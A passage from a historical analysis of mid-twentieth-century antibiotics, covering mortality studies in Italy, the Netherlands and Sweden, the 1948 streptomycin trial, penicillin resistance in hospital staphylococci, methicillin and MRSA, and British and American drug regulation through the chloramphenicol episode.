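| Typhoid | −10% | −2% | no |

The Dutch and Swedish results match only for syphilis and typhoid. Drugs that cured scarlet fever in the Netherlands would also have cured it in Sweden, so the difference probably has more to do with method or with what else was happening in each country. Mackenbach measured percentage changes. Hemminki and Paakkulainen used linear regression, which measures changes in the number of deaths if it is applied to the death rates themselves. Suppose a disease kills 100 people a year, then 50 ten years later, then 5 after another ten. The percentage fall rises from 50% to 90%, but the fall in numbers shrinks from 50 to 45. A linear regression can therefore miss a drug's effect on a disease that is already becoming rare.

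The Dutch figures have a weakness too. Deaths from influenza, a virus that antibiotics cannot treat, fell by 1% a year before the war and 5% a year after it. Antibiotics treat the bacterial pneumonia that often follows influenza, but something else may also have sped up the decline. The McKinlays had warned against before-and-after comparisons in general, because the trend before a treatment is a poor guide to what would have happened later without it. A comparison with other diseases over the same years is more reliable.

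### Penicillin in postwar Italy

Italy is a good place to make that comparison. In 1945 and 1946 penicillin reached Italian civilians only as small amounts of international aid, though people with money and connections could buy it on the black market. In 1947 it became generally available, free to any patient with a doctor's prescription.

Alsan, Atella and colleagues (2019), in *Technological Progress and Health Convergence*, studied deaths in 18 Italian regions from 1924 to 1955. They classed 15 causes of death as treatable with penicillin and 79, including cancer, diabetes and influenza, as not treatable, and left out 15 doubtful ones. Like the economists who studied sulfonamides in America, they used difference-in-differences. Deaths in the two groups followed similar trends before 1947, but by 1948 deaths from the treatable causes were clearly falling faster.

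Before 1947, the average treatable cause of death killed 0.469 people per 1,000 each year. Afterwards, this rate fell by 0.272 per 1,000 more than the rate for other causes, a difference equal to 58% of the pre-1947 rate for treatable causes. The paper's introduction gives 66%, but its main results imply 58%. A version of the model that uses logarithms, and so measures percentage changes, implies a smaller fall of about 46%.

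Penicillin alone cannot account for the full 58%. Italy recorded nine of the treatable causes of death separately throughout the period: tuberculosis, syphilis, typhoid, meningitis, pneumonia, bronchitis, appendicitis, peritonitis and nephritis (inflammation of the kidneys). The number of observations in the main comparison matches these nine. Penicillin does not work against tuberculosis and does little against typhoid, but streptomycin and chloramphenicol, which treat them, came into use in the same postwar years. The 58% is better read as the combined effect of the new antibiotics and anything else that affected deaths from those nine diseases after 1947.

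People whom penicillin saved from pneumonia later died of something else, which adds deaths to the comparison group and makes the drug look more effective than it was. To limit this, the economists also ran the comparison with the series ending in 1950, before many of those later deaths could have happened. The difference shrank to about 0.12 per 1,000, less than half the main estimate, and they treat it as a lower bound. Part of the gap between the two estimates may be because the drugs had reached fewer Italians by 1950.

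Recovery from the war could also explain some of the fall, since infections spread in wartime and recede afterwards. But leaving out 1943 to 1945 made little difference to the results, and deaths fell slightly less in the regions that had suffered most in the war, where recovery should have produced a larger fall. The regional comparison is weak evidence, because dividing the regions by war deaths gives exactly the same two estimates as dividing them by earlier mortality. The economists had probably split the regions into much the same groups both times.

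Alsan and colleagues focused mainly on inequality between Italian regions, where life expectancy had differed by as much as 12 years in the 1920s. After 1947 the spread between regions in deaths from treatable causes shrank by 68%, which accounted for 40% of the convergence in overall mortality. The spread in deaths from other causes hardly changed. Drugs can reach places without piped water, and as late as the 1950s only about half of Italian homes had drinking water. NBER's *Reductions in Mortality Rates and Health Disparities with the Introduction of Penicillin* (2019), a summary of the study, concludes that penicillin reduced disparities.

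A drug that cuts deaths by 58% everywhere also shrinks the gaps between regions by 58%, even if poorer regions benefit no more than others. Most of the convergence therefore shows only that penicillin reached the poorer regions about as well as the richer ones. Even that was an achievement, since sulfonamides had reduced death rates less among Black Americans than among white Americans.

### The streptomycin trial

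Tuberculous meningitis had almost always been fatal, so any recovery was evidence that streptomycin worked. Doctors could not judge the drug this way for most forms of lung tuberculosis, because even very ill patients often recovered without treatment. Britain's Medical Research Council tested streptomycin for lung disease in a trial reported in 1948. The country was short of dollars and could buy only a little of the drug. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that, with so little available, it would be unethical not to find out how much it helped.

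In *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, Crofton (2004) describes the trial from his time as a young doctor on the wards of the Brompton Hospital in London. The patients were 15 to 30 years old and had severe, recent tuberculosis in both lungs that was unsuitable for collapse treatment. Once the coordinating centre had accepted a patient, staff opened the next in a series of numbered envelopes. The card inside assigned the patient to either streptomycin and bed rest or bed rest alone, and random numbers determined the order of the cards. Nobody could know the next assignment in advance, so nobody could steer a promising patient towards the drug. James Lind Library's *Medical Research Council (1948)* calls the trial's report a landmark because it described these precautions in detail. The specialists who read the X-rays did not know which treatment a patient had received,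 and the patients did not know they were in a trial.

The table uses Crofton's figures. Some accounts count 14 deaths, not 15, in the bed-rest group in the first six months.

| Period | Deaths with streptomycin | Deaths with bed rest alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First six months | 4 of 55 (7%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Next six months | 8 of 51 (16%) | 9 of 37 (24%) |
| Whole year | 12 of 55 (22%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

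Streptomycin roughly halved deaths over the year, and chance alone would produce so large a difference in only about one in a hundred such trials. Most of the benefit came early. Crofton saw patients improve at first and then get worse as their bacteria became resistant. The organisers had planned six months of treatment but stopped it after four. At six months, 47 of the 55 streptomycin patients still had tuberculosis bacteria in their sputum, hardly fewer than the 50 of 52 in the other group.

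Bignall, Clegg and colleagues (1950), in *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin*, report that 35 of 41 patients (85%) in the first trial developed strongly resistant bacteria, usually within two months. Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, put the figure at 20%. The 1950 count is more credible because several of the doctors who made it had worked with these patients, and because about 70% of patients who took streptomycin alone in the next trial also developed resistance.

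A few bacteria in each patient were resistant before treatment began. The drug killed the susceptible ones and left the resistant ones to multiply, a process called selection. In one set of samples, resistant bacteria rose from 1 in 88,750 to 1 in 367 after five weeks of treatment. Bignall and colleagues hoped that resistant bacteria might die out during breaks from the drug. They randomly assigned 45 patients to four schedules, two of which had breaks of a week or a month, but resistance appeared equally soon in all four groups.

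Streptomycin worked much better when doctors combined it with para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), a synthetic drug for tuberculosis, and at most 9% of patients then developed resistance to streptomycin. Doctors later added isoniazid, and the three-drug combination was the first treatment that reliably cured the disease. If one bacterium in 100,000 resists each drug, only one in 10<sup>15</sup> resists all three, and even a severely ill patient carries only about 10<sup>10</sup> bacteria.

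### Syphilis and the cure that patients could finish

Both the Dutch and the Swedish studies found that syphilis deaths fell faster after the new drugs arrived, and many accounts credit penicillin with the decline. *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, compared American syphilis deaths with their earlier trend and found no year between 1916 and 2015 in which the death rate fell by as much as ten years of normal progress. The largest drop equalled about five years of that progress and came around 1940, before American doctors had penicillin.

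This timing is puzzling. In 1938 Thomas Parran, the US Surgeon General, began a national campaign of public education, blood tests and treatment clinics, which may have helped. But syphilis usually kills people many years after they catch it, so better treatment, whether from a campaign or a drug, should reduce deaths slowly. Reported cases should fall sooner. They fell by about 80% in the fifteen years after 1941, and the largest drop, in 1944, equalled about four years of progress at the earlier rate. That comparison is rough because AI Impacts had only three years of earlier figures.

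Doctors could already cure syphilis before penicillin. In 1910 they began using Salvarsan, a drug containing arsenic, and later combined drugs of this kind with the metal bismuth. More than 90% of patients who finished this treatment recovered. But it took about a year of injections, with side effects that could be serious, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received the minimum dose needed for a cure. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly all patients could complete the course. In good series it cured 80–85% of them. Its effect on everyone who began treatment was therefore very different:

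share of all patients cured = share who finish × cure rate among those who finish

This gives about 23% (25% × 90%) for arsenic and bismuth and about 80% for penicillin. American results worsened for a time after May 1944, when only 60% of patients had clear blood tests at 11 months, but that was still more than twice the figure for arsenic and bismuth. These numbers are approximate, because doctors did not always define a cure in the same way and some patients who gave up arsenic early may have recovered anyway. Still, penicillin could have a slightly lower cure rate than the old drugs among patients who finished treatment and a cure rate more than three times as high among all patients.

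One early course of penicillin required sixty or more injections in seven and a half days, so patients had to stay in hospital. In 1945 doctors introduced a preparation of the drug in oil and beeswax that made it practical to treat syphilis without admitting the patient.

Tuberculosis remained much harder to treat, because patients had to take the three-drug combination for one to two years to be cured. In Edinburgh, where Crofton became professor in 1952, his team traced treatment failures to resistance, which arose when doctors prescribed badly or patients did not take their drugs. With careful prescribing and a well-organised service, the team eventually cured every patient with tuberculosis of the lungs, a result so good that other doctors did not believe it for several years. Elsewhere, health workers later began watching patients take each dose.

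## Resistance and hospital epidemics, 1940 to 1961

Doctors limited resistance in tuberculosis by giving several drugs together. They treated most other infections with one drug at a time, and resistant staphylococci soon became a serious problem in hospitals. At a London hospital, about one in eight staphylococcal samples was resistant to penicillin in 1946, and more than half were by 1948.

### How treatment selects resistant bacteria

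Selection needs only a few resistant bacteria at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that a wound contains 100 million bacteria, 10 of them resistant, and that a course of penicillin kills 99.999% of the susceptible ones and none of the resistant ones. About 1% of the survivors are then resistant. If both kinds grow back at the same rate until there are 100 million again, a second course leaves a population that is about 99.9% resistant.

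| Stage | Susceptible | Resistant | Share resistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before treatment | almost 100 million | 10 | 0.00001% |
| After the first course | about 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| After regrowth | about 99 million | about 1 million | 1% |
| After the second course | about 990 | about 1 million | 99.9% |

The drug killed the bacteria that competed with the resistant ones, but no individual bacterium changed during treatment. In a real infection the patient's defences usually kill the survivors, so most patients recover without a second course. But penicillin also reaches bacteria that live harmlessly in the nose, throat and gut. The body does not clear these, so resistant ones can multiply there and later spread to other people.

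### Penicillinase and mobile genes

Some bacteria make penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks penicillin's beta-lactam ring before the drug can stop the cell from building its wall. Staphylococci carry the gene for this enzyme on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the chromosome, according to *Resistance of Gram-Positive Bacteria to Current Antibacterial Agents and Overcoming Approaches*. A bacterium passes on its genes when it divides, but it can also copy a plasmid into a neighbour, even one of another species, usually by direct contact. One plasmid can carry resistance genes against several drugs, so a bacterium can become resistant to all of them at once.

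According to *The Silent Pandemic*, scientists in Japan discovered in the early 1960s that harmless gut bacteria could pass resistance to dangerous ones. Since 1957, doctors there had found more dysentery bacteria each year that resisted several drugs. The scientists who warned about penicillin in the 1940s therefore did not know about this kind of transfer.

### What scientists knew by 1945

Bacteriologists had seen microbes adapt to poisons long before penicillin. *Negotiating hospital infections* (Condrau and Kirk, 2011) cites a French paper of 1887 on bacteria becoming used to antiseptics. In 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain of the Oxford group found penicillinase in *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. When they kept penicillin with an extract of the bacteria at body temperature for three hours, the penicillin lost all its activity, while penicillin kept without the extract lost none.

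The Oxford group's 1941 paper on its first patients also described growing staphylococci in slowly increasing amounts of penicillin for 15 weeks. By the end, the bacteria could multiply in a thousand times the concentration that had originally stopped them. In 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon of Boston University also produced resistance in the laboratory and reported resistant staphylococci from hospital patients. Two years later W. M. M. Kirby described extracting a "highly potent penicillin inactivator" from resistant staphylococci, in a paper listed in *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?* (2001).

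In his Nobel lecture of December 1945, Fleming said that penicillin was practically non-poisonous, so doctors need not worry about overdoses, but that there "may be a danger" in under-dosage. He feared that once shops sold penicillin, "the ignorant man" might take too little and make his microbes resistant.

Other doctors were less worried. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, quotes a physician who argued in 1944 that penicillin was less likely than the sulfonamides to breed resistance, because patients could not easily treat themselves with it. In 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka found that resistant bacteria could become susceptible again after contact with susceptible strains. She still advised careful use but doubted that all staphylococci would soon be resistant.

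Scientists had foreseen resistance, though they disagreed about how bad it would get. Britain acted on the danger in 1947 by restricting penicillin sales by law.

### Was underdosing the cause?

Stewart, who compares the episode with AI risk, accepts Fleming's explanation. Underdosing can cause resistance. A weak dose may spare slightly resistant bacteria, and further weak doses then favour their more resistant descendants, as in the Oxford experiment. But penicillin resistance in hospitals arose mainly in another way.

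*Hospital Cross-Infection* (Gillespie, 1958), an address by the pathologist of the Bristol hospitals, points out that a small share of staphylococci already made penicillinase before doctors had penicillin. Gillespie even said that no staphylococcus had become resistant to the drug; the naturally resistant strains had simply multiplied wherever hospitals used it. Most early patients received penicillin by injection from doctors and nurses. Stewart dates the first commercial oral penicillin to 1951, when resistant staphylococci were already common in hospitals.

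The illustrative wound shows why dose matters less for such strains. A weaker course that killed only 99% of the susceptible bacteria would leave a million of them alongside the 10 resistant ones, so the resistant share would be 0.001% instead of 1%. The patient would be worse off, but the fully resistant bacteria would gain less of an advantage.

Maxwell Finland, a physician at Boston City Hospital who studied resistance for decades, collected evidence that ordinary treatment is enough for resistance to appear. In *Emergence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospitals, 1935-1975* (1979), he recalls treating urinary infections with large doses of streptomycin, 4 or 6 grams a day. Highly resistant bacteria appeared anyway, and they typically withstood about 2,000 times as much of the drug as bacteria found before treatment. Making the urine alkaline, which helps streptomycin work better, generally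 prevented this. Fleming was therefore right that more effective treatment can sometimes keep resistance from appearing.

Finland also describes an experiment in which researchers gave chloramphenicol by mouth to 30 of the 100 residents of a state school for two weeks. The share of *E. coli* resistant to the drug rose to nearly 90% in the treated residents and about 20% in the others. In the nose, resistant staphylococci rose from none to 68% in the treated residents and 40% in the others. Resistance in the gut fell back over the next four weeks. The residents were carrying these bacteria harmlessly, and many who acquired resistant ones had taken no drug, so their own dosing could not have been the cause.

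The advice to finish every course of antibiotics rests partly on Fleming's reasoning. This advice is sound for tuberculosis, because patients who stop early often relapse and may then have resistant bacteria. The case is weaker for many common infections. Once the drug has cured the infection, extra days only give resistant bacteria elsewhere in the body more time to multiply. But a patient who feels better may not be cured, and a relapse means another course. Doctors therefore need trials to find the shortest course that reliably cures each infection.

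### Mary Barber and the hospital staphylococcus

The bacteriologist Mary Barber began tracking resistance at Hammersmith Hospital in London soon after the war. She had found very few resistant staphylococci from before 1944. The table combines her figures with Gillespie's for Bristol and those of the Medical Officer of Health for Barking, east of London. Barber's figures come from *The Silent Pandemic* and Time's *Cooling the Hot Staph*.

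| Date | Where the staphylococci came from | Resistant to penicillin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1946 | Hammersmith Hospital | 12.5% |
| June 1947 | Hammersmith Hospital | 38% |
| 1948 | Hammersmith Hospital | 59% |
| Late 1957 | Hammersmith Hospital | 88% |
| 1958 | Bristol, hospital patients and nurses | over 80% |
| 1959 | Barking, hospital patients | 82% |
| 1959 | Barking, outpatients | 47% |

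King's College London gives Barber's 1947 result as 30% of 100 patients, within the range she reported for 1946–47. The Royal Society of Biology credits her with being the first to recognise that a small minority of bacteria that destroyed penicillin were multiplying and replacing the rest.

In 1948 Barber wrote that many people had come to regard penicillin as "in the nature of a charm". She objected especially to doctors giving it so freely to prevent infection. After moving to St Thomas's Hospital that year, she found that nurses soon carried resistant staphylococci in their noses after starting on the wards, and helped to spread them between patients. The hospital air could also contribute, since a 1958 study cited by Gillespie found traces of penicillin in it from nurses filling syringes.

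Hospitals were also getting busier. Condrau and Kirk report that the number of beds in England and Wales rose by about 6% up to 1954, while the number of patients rose by about 24%. More patients per bed gave bacteria of every kind more chances to spread, so some of the growth in hospital infection would probably have happened without antibiotics. But crowding alone would not favour resistant strains over susceptible ones.

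Resistance spread more slowly outside hospitals. In Bristol, penicillin-resistant staphylococci caused 4% of boils and septic hands in 1949–52 and 30% in 1957–58. They caused 80% of breast abscesses, which women typically developed at home after giving birth in hospital.

### The 80/81 strain

Bacteriologists used phage typing to find out whether patients had caught the same strain of staphylococcus. They exposed each sample to a numbered set of bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria, and noted which ones burst the bacteria in it. The most notorious strain of the 1950s was named after viruses 80 and 81, which burst it.

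Doctors first identified one strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* in newborn babies in Australia in 1953, according to *Decoding the evolutionary history of ST30 Staphylococcus aureus*. It spread around the world and caused skin infections, pneumonia and fatal sepsis. *Intertwining clonality and resistance* describes outbreaks in nurseries in the United States, Australia and Europe. Babies developed abscesses, their mothers developed breast abscesses, and the strain persisted in their families. It resisted penicillin, streptomycin and the tetracyclines.

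The 80/81 strain was unusually virulent as well as resistant. In a Bristol maternity hospital, 12 of 29 babies (41%) who carried staphylococci from the wider group that includes 80/81 on the navel later had skin infections, compared with 5 of 61 (8%) who carried other types. Antibiotic use gave the strain an advantage in hospitals but does not explain why it made so many carriers ill.

The 80/81 strain cannot fully explain the rise of penicillin resistance, although *Using genomics to understand meticillin- and vancomycin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus infections* links the rise to that single strain. More than half of Barber's staphylococci were resistant five years before anyone identified 80/81, and Gillespie found several resistant strains succeeding one another on the same wards.

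### Serious infections in Boston

Finland's group counted bloodstream infections at Boston City Hospital in selected years, before and after each new drug came into use. *Bacteremia at Boston City Hospital* (McGowan, Barnes and Finland, 1975) contains the longest series. The percentages are the share of cases in which the patient died during the same hospital stay.

| Year | All cases per 1,000 admissions | Died | *Staph. aureus* cases | Died | Pneumococcus cases | Died |
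| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1935 | 7.4 | 58% | 66 | 47% | 100 | 78% |
| 1941 | 9.8 | 37% | 145 | 30% | 140 | 36% |
| 1947 | 12.2 | 30% | 100 | 19% | 99 | 25% |
| 1951 | 12.1 | 35% | 117 | 33% | 104 | 42% |
| 1957 | 17.8 | 39% | 225 | 40% | 82 | 28% |
| 1961 | 24.2 | 39% | 183 | 48% | 100 | 34% |
| 1972 | 28.0 | 31% | 87 | 36% | 108 | 15% |

Pneumococcal infection remained about as common, but far fewer patients died of it. The death rate among patients infected with *Staphylococcus aureus*, the species behind the hospital epidemics, fell by more than half between 1935 and 1947 and then climbed most of the way back. Because cases had also multiplied, about 90 patients with staphylococcal bloodstream infections died in 1957, compared with about 31 in 1935. Cases that began in hospital rose from 29 to 118.

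Other bacteria that the early drugs had little effect on also became more common. *Proteus*, which lives in the gut, caused 6 bloodstream infections in 1935 and 65 in 1955. Antibiotics can favour resistant species by killing susceptible ones, much as they favour resistant strains within one species.

The figures do not prove that resistance caused the extra deaths. McGowan and colleagues did not record which infections were resistant, and they warn that medicine and the hospital's patients had changed in other ways. People aged 60 or over, always the most likely to die, made up about a fifth of cases in 1935 and half in 1957. Influenza had raised the staphylococcal count in 1941 and may have done so again in 1957, another epidemic year. Laboratory counts can also miss infections in patients who have already received antibiotics. Finland, Jones and Barnes found more than 20 such patients in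 1957 who had pneumococci in the blood and signs of meningitis, but whose spinal fluid grew nothing because of the earlier treatment.

But age cannot explain why staphylococcal infections increased so much more than pneumococcal ones, and Finland had direct evidence that resistance was killing people. The Harvard Crimson's *Med School Professor Shows New Germ* (1952) reports that he found "an appreciable number of fatalities" among patients infected with penicillin-resistant staphylococci. He urged doctors not to give penicillin for common colds unless there was a danger of serious infection.

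Recorded American deaths from staphylococcal blood infection also rose, from 54 in 1949 to 390 in 1959, according to Dauer's *Mortality From Infections*. These counts are much too low, since the national total for 1957 was only 217, little more than twice the number who died with such infections at one Boston hospital. Most death certificates for blood infections did not name the bacterium, and Dauer counted only deaths in which infection was the underlying cause. In England and Wales, deaths from blood infections of all kinds fell from 3.3 per million in 1949 to 2.2 in 1957. Even if the true American number was several times higher than Dauer's count, it was small beside the tens of thousands of deaths a year that antibacterial drugs had helped to prevent.

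### Restricting drugs and stopping the spread

In the early 1950s, doctors in Chicago showed how quickly a hospital's choice of antibiotics could change resistance in its bacteria. Most of the staphylococci in their hospital resisted penicillin and chlortetracycline, but all were susceptible to erythromycin, a new drug. The doctors replaced both older drugs with erythromycin. Within six months, more than 70% of staphylococci were highly resistant to it, and resistance to the older drugs had declined. When the doctors went back to the older drugs, both trends reversed. Maxwell Finland considered this clear proof that heavy use of a drug drives resistance to it.

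Barber tried restricting most of the common antibiotics at the same time. After late 1957 her team banned them on seven Hammersmith wards unless a doctor could show that one was clearly the best for the patient, and even then the doctor had to give a second drug with it. On some wards nobody could give penicillin. Elsewhere, staff had to inject it in a side room from a sealed cartridge to keep it out of the air.

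Among 5,239 patients there were 452 staphylococcal infections. Infections became only slightly less frequent, but they were less severe, and many more responded to penicillin and tetracycline. The fall in severity is weaker evidence for the policy than the fall in resistance, because virulent strains came and went in hospitals anyway. The MRC London Institute of Medical Sciences attributes the policy's success partly to Barber's influence over her colleagues, who agreed to follow strict rules. Other hospitals could not count on their staff to agree to such rules.

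Gillespie thought that more sensible prescribing would not be enough and concentrated on stopping bacteria from spreading. When the 80 type reached the Bristol children's hospital in March 1956, it soon caused more infections than all other staphylococci there. Two children who were already ill died, and the hospital postponed non-urgent surgery. Staff swabbed every nose and open wound, treated carriers with antiseptic ointment and isolated infected patients. The strain disappeared but later came back in the same way, and the hospital had to keep precautions in place permanently.

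On three surgical wards, Gillespie's group found that 1% of closed wounds caught staphylococci in the operating theatre, while 38% of open or drained wounds caught them on the ward. One ward then introduced every precaution the group could think of, including disinfecting blankets and baths and putting antiseptic ointment in each patient's nose. Theatre infections among that ward's patients fell from 8 in 286 operations to 2 in 450. The numbers are small, but a fall this large would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. Gillespie suspected that patients had been carrying ward bacteria into theatre on their blankets.

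The same methods worked against resistant gut bacteria. Nearly three-quarters of men who had prostate operations in Bristol developed urinary infections, mostly from other patients' bacteria. Surgeons had been draining urine into open pails. A sealed drainage system cut the infection rate to 57%, and better disinfection of instruments cut it to 22%.

By 1945 at least one London hospital, King's College, had a committee on cross-infection, and bacteriologists gained more say in how hospitals worked. But routine treatment of nasal carriers caused "staff unrest", in a phrase Condrau and Kirk quote. Some experts thought that carriers should also dry-clean their clothes and ideally go on holiday to pick up a harmless strain. Newspapers reported in 1960 that a patient who caught an infection stayed in hospital 21 days longer, so prevention might have paid for itself. But hospitals short of money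 found it easier to justify spending on the patients they already had than on prevention.

### Methicillin

Gillespie hoped that chemists would alter penicillin so that penicillinase could not destroy it. If they did, he said in 1958, "the staphylococcal problem would be solved". Doctors began using such a drug, methicillin, in 1959.

Methicillin is a penicillin with a different group of atoms attached. This group makes it hard for penicillinase to reach the beta-lactam ring, but the drug can still disable the enzymes that build the bacterial cell wall. Methicillin controlled penicillin-resistant infections well, but in 1961 the British bacteriologist Patricia Jevons reported staphylococcal strains that resisted it. Doctors later called them methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, or MRSA.

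*Prevalence and Therapies of Antibiotic-Resistance in Staphylococcus aureus* explains that these bacteria had a gene, *mecA*, for an extra wall-building enzyme. Methicillin, like most other penicillins and related drugs, binds poorly to this enzyme, so the cell can keep building its wall while the drug disables its other wall-building enzymes. The bacteria could therefore survive methicillin without destroying it, and making the drug more resistant to penicillinase would not have helped.

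Barber (1961), in *Methicillin-resistant staphylococci*, repeatedly grew 18 strains in methicillin. All became more resistant, and none destroyed the drug. Eight, including four that had been susceptible to ordinary penicillin, could grow in very high concentrations.

MRSA took longer to become a widespread problem. Finland's laboratory found none among more than 1,000 samples of *Staph. aureus* tested before 1967, and only 1.4% were resistant to methicillin in 1968. But in Denmark, MRSA made up 45% of *Staph. aureus* from bloodstream infections by 1971. Resistance to other drugs declined in several hospitals after methicillin arrived, and the 80/81 epidemic faded at about the same time. Methicillin probably helped, but the epidemic had run for about a decade, and the strain became less common in newborns before infections in adults declined. Hospitals had also begun to keep staphylococci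 off babies. In one Bristol nursery, a disinfectant powder cut the share of babies with staphylococci in their noses from 52% to 17%.

### Why the problem looked manageable

Between 1946 and 1959 doctors gained streptomycin, the tetracyclines, chloramphenicol, erythromycin and methicillin. Staphylococci were at first susceptible to each, so if one antibiotic failed, a doctor could usually try another. In 1953 the Australian immunologist Macfarlane Burnet expected the "virtual elimination" of infectious disease as an important part of social life.

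Many clinicians knew that each drug might not last. Condrau and Kirk quote a common saying among them, "use the new drug while it still acts". A 1952 article in *The Lancet* said there was much sense in this, but discouraged indiscriminate use. A doctor's duty was to the patient on the ward, who might die that week, while resistance would do its harm later and mostly to other people. Bacteriologists, who tracked bacteria through the whole hospital, were more likely to see that harm.

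Researchers in London, Bristol, Boston and Chicago worked on resistance in the 1950s, which is hard to reconcile with Stewart's claim that research interest was even lower than in the 1940s. Stewart attributes the low interest perhaps to optimism about new drugs, and that optimism was real. In 1956 the *British Medical Journal* called resistant staphylococcal infection the "most disquieting feature of present-day hospital practice". In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on resistance, which Maxwell Finland attended along with Selman Waksman, whose laboratory had found streptomycin. The experts could not agree on a definition of resistance, and the WHO did not take on international monitoring. *The Silent Pandemic* suggests that excessive trust in researchers and drug companies was partly to blame.

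The Chicago experiment suggested that hospitals could manage resistance by resting a drug until bacteria became susceptible again, but resistance to penicillin and chlortetracycline returned as soon as doctors resumed using them. Gillespie also noticed that staphylococci resistant to the newer drugs were nearly always resistant to penicillin. These strains flourished wherever any drug they resisted was in use, so resting one drug might achieve little while doctors kept using the others. Hospitals could stay ahead of resistance only as long as new drugs arrived at least as fast as old ones failed, and according to Stewart, discovery began to slow in the late 1960s.

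## Laws and rules for antibiotics, 1945 to 1970

While hospitals struggled with resistant staphylococci, governments had to decide who could buy antibiotics and what companies had to prove before selling them. Britain restricted penicillin in 1947 because of resistance. The United States made its rules mainly in response to other harms, such as toxic side effects and ineffective drugs. In 1953 Britain relaxed its rule to let farmers fatten pigs and poultry with antibiotics, and British experts disputed whether this was dangerous for much of the next sixteen years.

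### Britain's Penicillin Act

At the start of 1947 British pharmacists needed a prescription to sell penicillin, under an order the government had issued to ration it when it was scarce. By then it was no longer scarce. British factories made 225 billion units that January, and the country exported 85 billion. In February the Conservative MP Sir John Mellor asked why the order was still in force. According to Hansard (1947), the official record of Parliament, a junior minister replied that Fleming and other experts had advised against free sale and that the government was drafting a law.

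Weak penicillin products were already reaching the public. In the same debate, the Labour MP John Lewis complained that any chemist would sell 500-unit tablets without a prescription. Each tablet contained a tenth of the single dose that Boston doctors had given burned patients in 1942, and a manufacturer had told Lewis that the tablets were useless. Another member said he had cured a bad throat in America with penicillin chewing gum.

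Aneurin Bevan, the health minister, presented the Penicillin Bill to the House of Commons in June. He had consulted Fleming, the ministry's advisers on venereal disease and pathology, and a professor of medicine. They all agreed that unrestricted sale would seriously endanger public health, because small quantities taken over a long time could produce resistance. According to Hansard, Bevan did not want penicillin to become "the plaything of quacks" who would put it in lipstick, rouge and face powder.

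The bill let only doctors, dentists, veterinary surgeons and people acting on their instructions supply penicillin to a patient. It did not restrict wholesale trade or exports. The minister could extend it to similar drugs by regulation, after consulting the Medical Research Council, which advised the government on medical science.

Several speakers misunderstood resistance. Bevan and Mellor both said that the patient's body got used to the drug. If that were true, careless users would mainly harm themselves, and the case for a law would be weaker. Two other members explained that the germs became resistant, and mentioned venereal infections among troops in Italy and Japan that penicillin no longer cured. According to *Sale of Penicillin* (1947), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the government's spokesman had already warned the Lords that a man might infect his wife and children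 with resistant germs.

Mellor accepted that some control was justified but called it "a novel step" to restrict a medicine that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug. He wanted the law to expire after five years, so that Parliament could review it when doctors knew more. Another Conservative, E. P. Smith, agreed that resistance made control necessary but objected to giving a minister power over substances not yet discovered (Hansard, 12 June, the day the Commons approved the bill in principle).

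Britain acted on Fleming's warning within two years of his Nobel lecture. The Act probably kept penicillin out of cosmetics and sweets. It was strict enough that in 1951 the government asked Parliament for an exemption so that merchant seamen could receive the drug on ships without a doctor (Hansard, 1951). In British Guiana that year, a member of the legislature held up a bottle of penicillin lozenges during a debate on a similar bill (Parliament of Guyana, 1951).

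But the Act dealt with the careless customers Fleming had feared, while resistance was growing fastest in hospitals, where doctors and nurses gave the drug. The law still allowed doctors to prescribe penicillin for colds.

### Prescription-only drugs in the United States

After the 1938 Act, American manufacturers largely decided for themselves whether to label a drug prescription-only. One company might sell a drug freely while another restricted the same drug to prescription, and pharmacists wanted clearer rules. In 1948 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Georgia pharmacist who had sold sulfathiazole, a sulfonamide, in a box without the required directions and warnings.

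The Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951 wrote the distinction between prescription and over-the-counter drugs into US federal law. A drug needed a prescription if it was habit-forming, or if its toxicity or the way patients had to take it made it unsafe without a doctor's supervision. This test concerned danger to the person taking the drug, whereas Britain had restricted penicillin, which was safe for most users, because misuse could make it ineffective for everyone.

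In practice, the two countries ended up with similar rules for antibiotics that patients swallowed or injected. Americans could buy weak antibiotic lozenges without a prescription into the 1960s, and they can still buy antibiotic ointments that way. Requiring prescriptions made doctors the people drug companies most needed to persuade.

### Chloramphenicol and the slow discovery of a rare harm

Parke-Davis, a Detroit company, began selling chloramphenicol in 1949 under the name Chloromycetin. The drug cured typhoid and typhus, which penicillin did not, and patients could take it by mouth. It seemed to have few side effects. Doctors soon prescribed it for sore throats, colds and acne, and it became the company's best-selling product.

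By 1950 doctors were reporting patients who had developed aplastic anaemia after taking chloramphenicol. In this disease the bone marrow stops making blood cells, and at the time most severe cases ended in death from bleeding or infection. In 1952 FDA inspectors searched hospital records across the country and found 410 cases of serious blood disease. In 177 of them the patient had definitely taken chloramphenicol, and in 61 it was the only drug the patient was known to have taken.

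The FDA asked a panel of the National Research Council for advice on chloramphenicol. The panel thought the drug too valuable to withdraw, and from August 1952 its label carried a warning against indiscriminate use and use for minor infections. Sales fell sharply. But Parke-Davis's salesmen told doctors that the FDA had cleared the drug, and sales largely recovered by the end of the decade. In the mid-1960s about four million Americans a year were still taking it, though few of them could have had typhoid. Use collapsed only after Senate hearings in 1967 and 1968 brought the deaths it had caused to public attention.

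Doctors had little chance of discovering the danger from their own patients. Ralph Wallerstein and other Californian physicians estimated in 1969 that the drug fatally damaged the marrow of roughly one patient in 25,000 to 40,000. Taking one in 30,000 as a round figure:

expected deaths = patients treated ÷ 30,000

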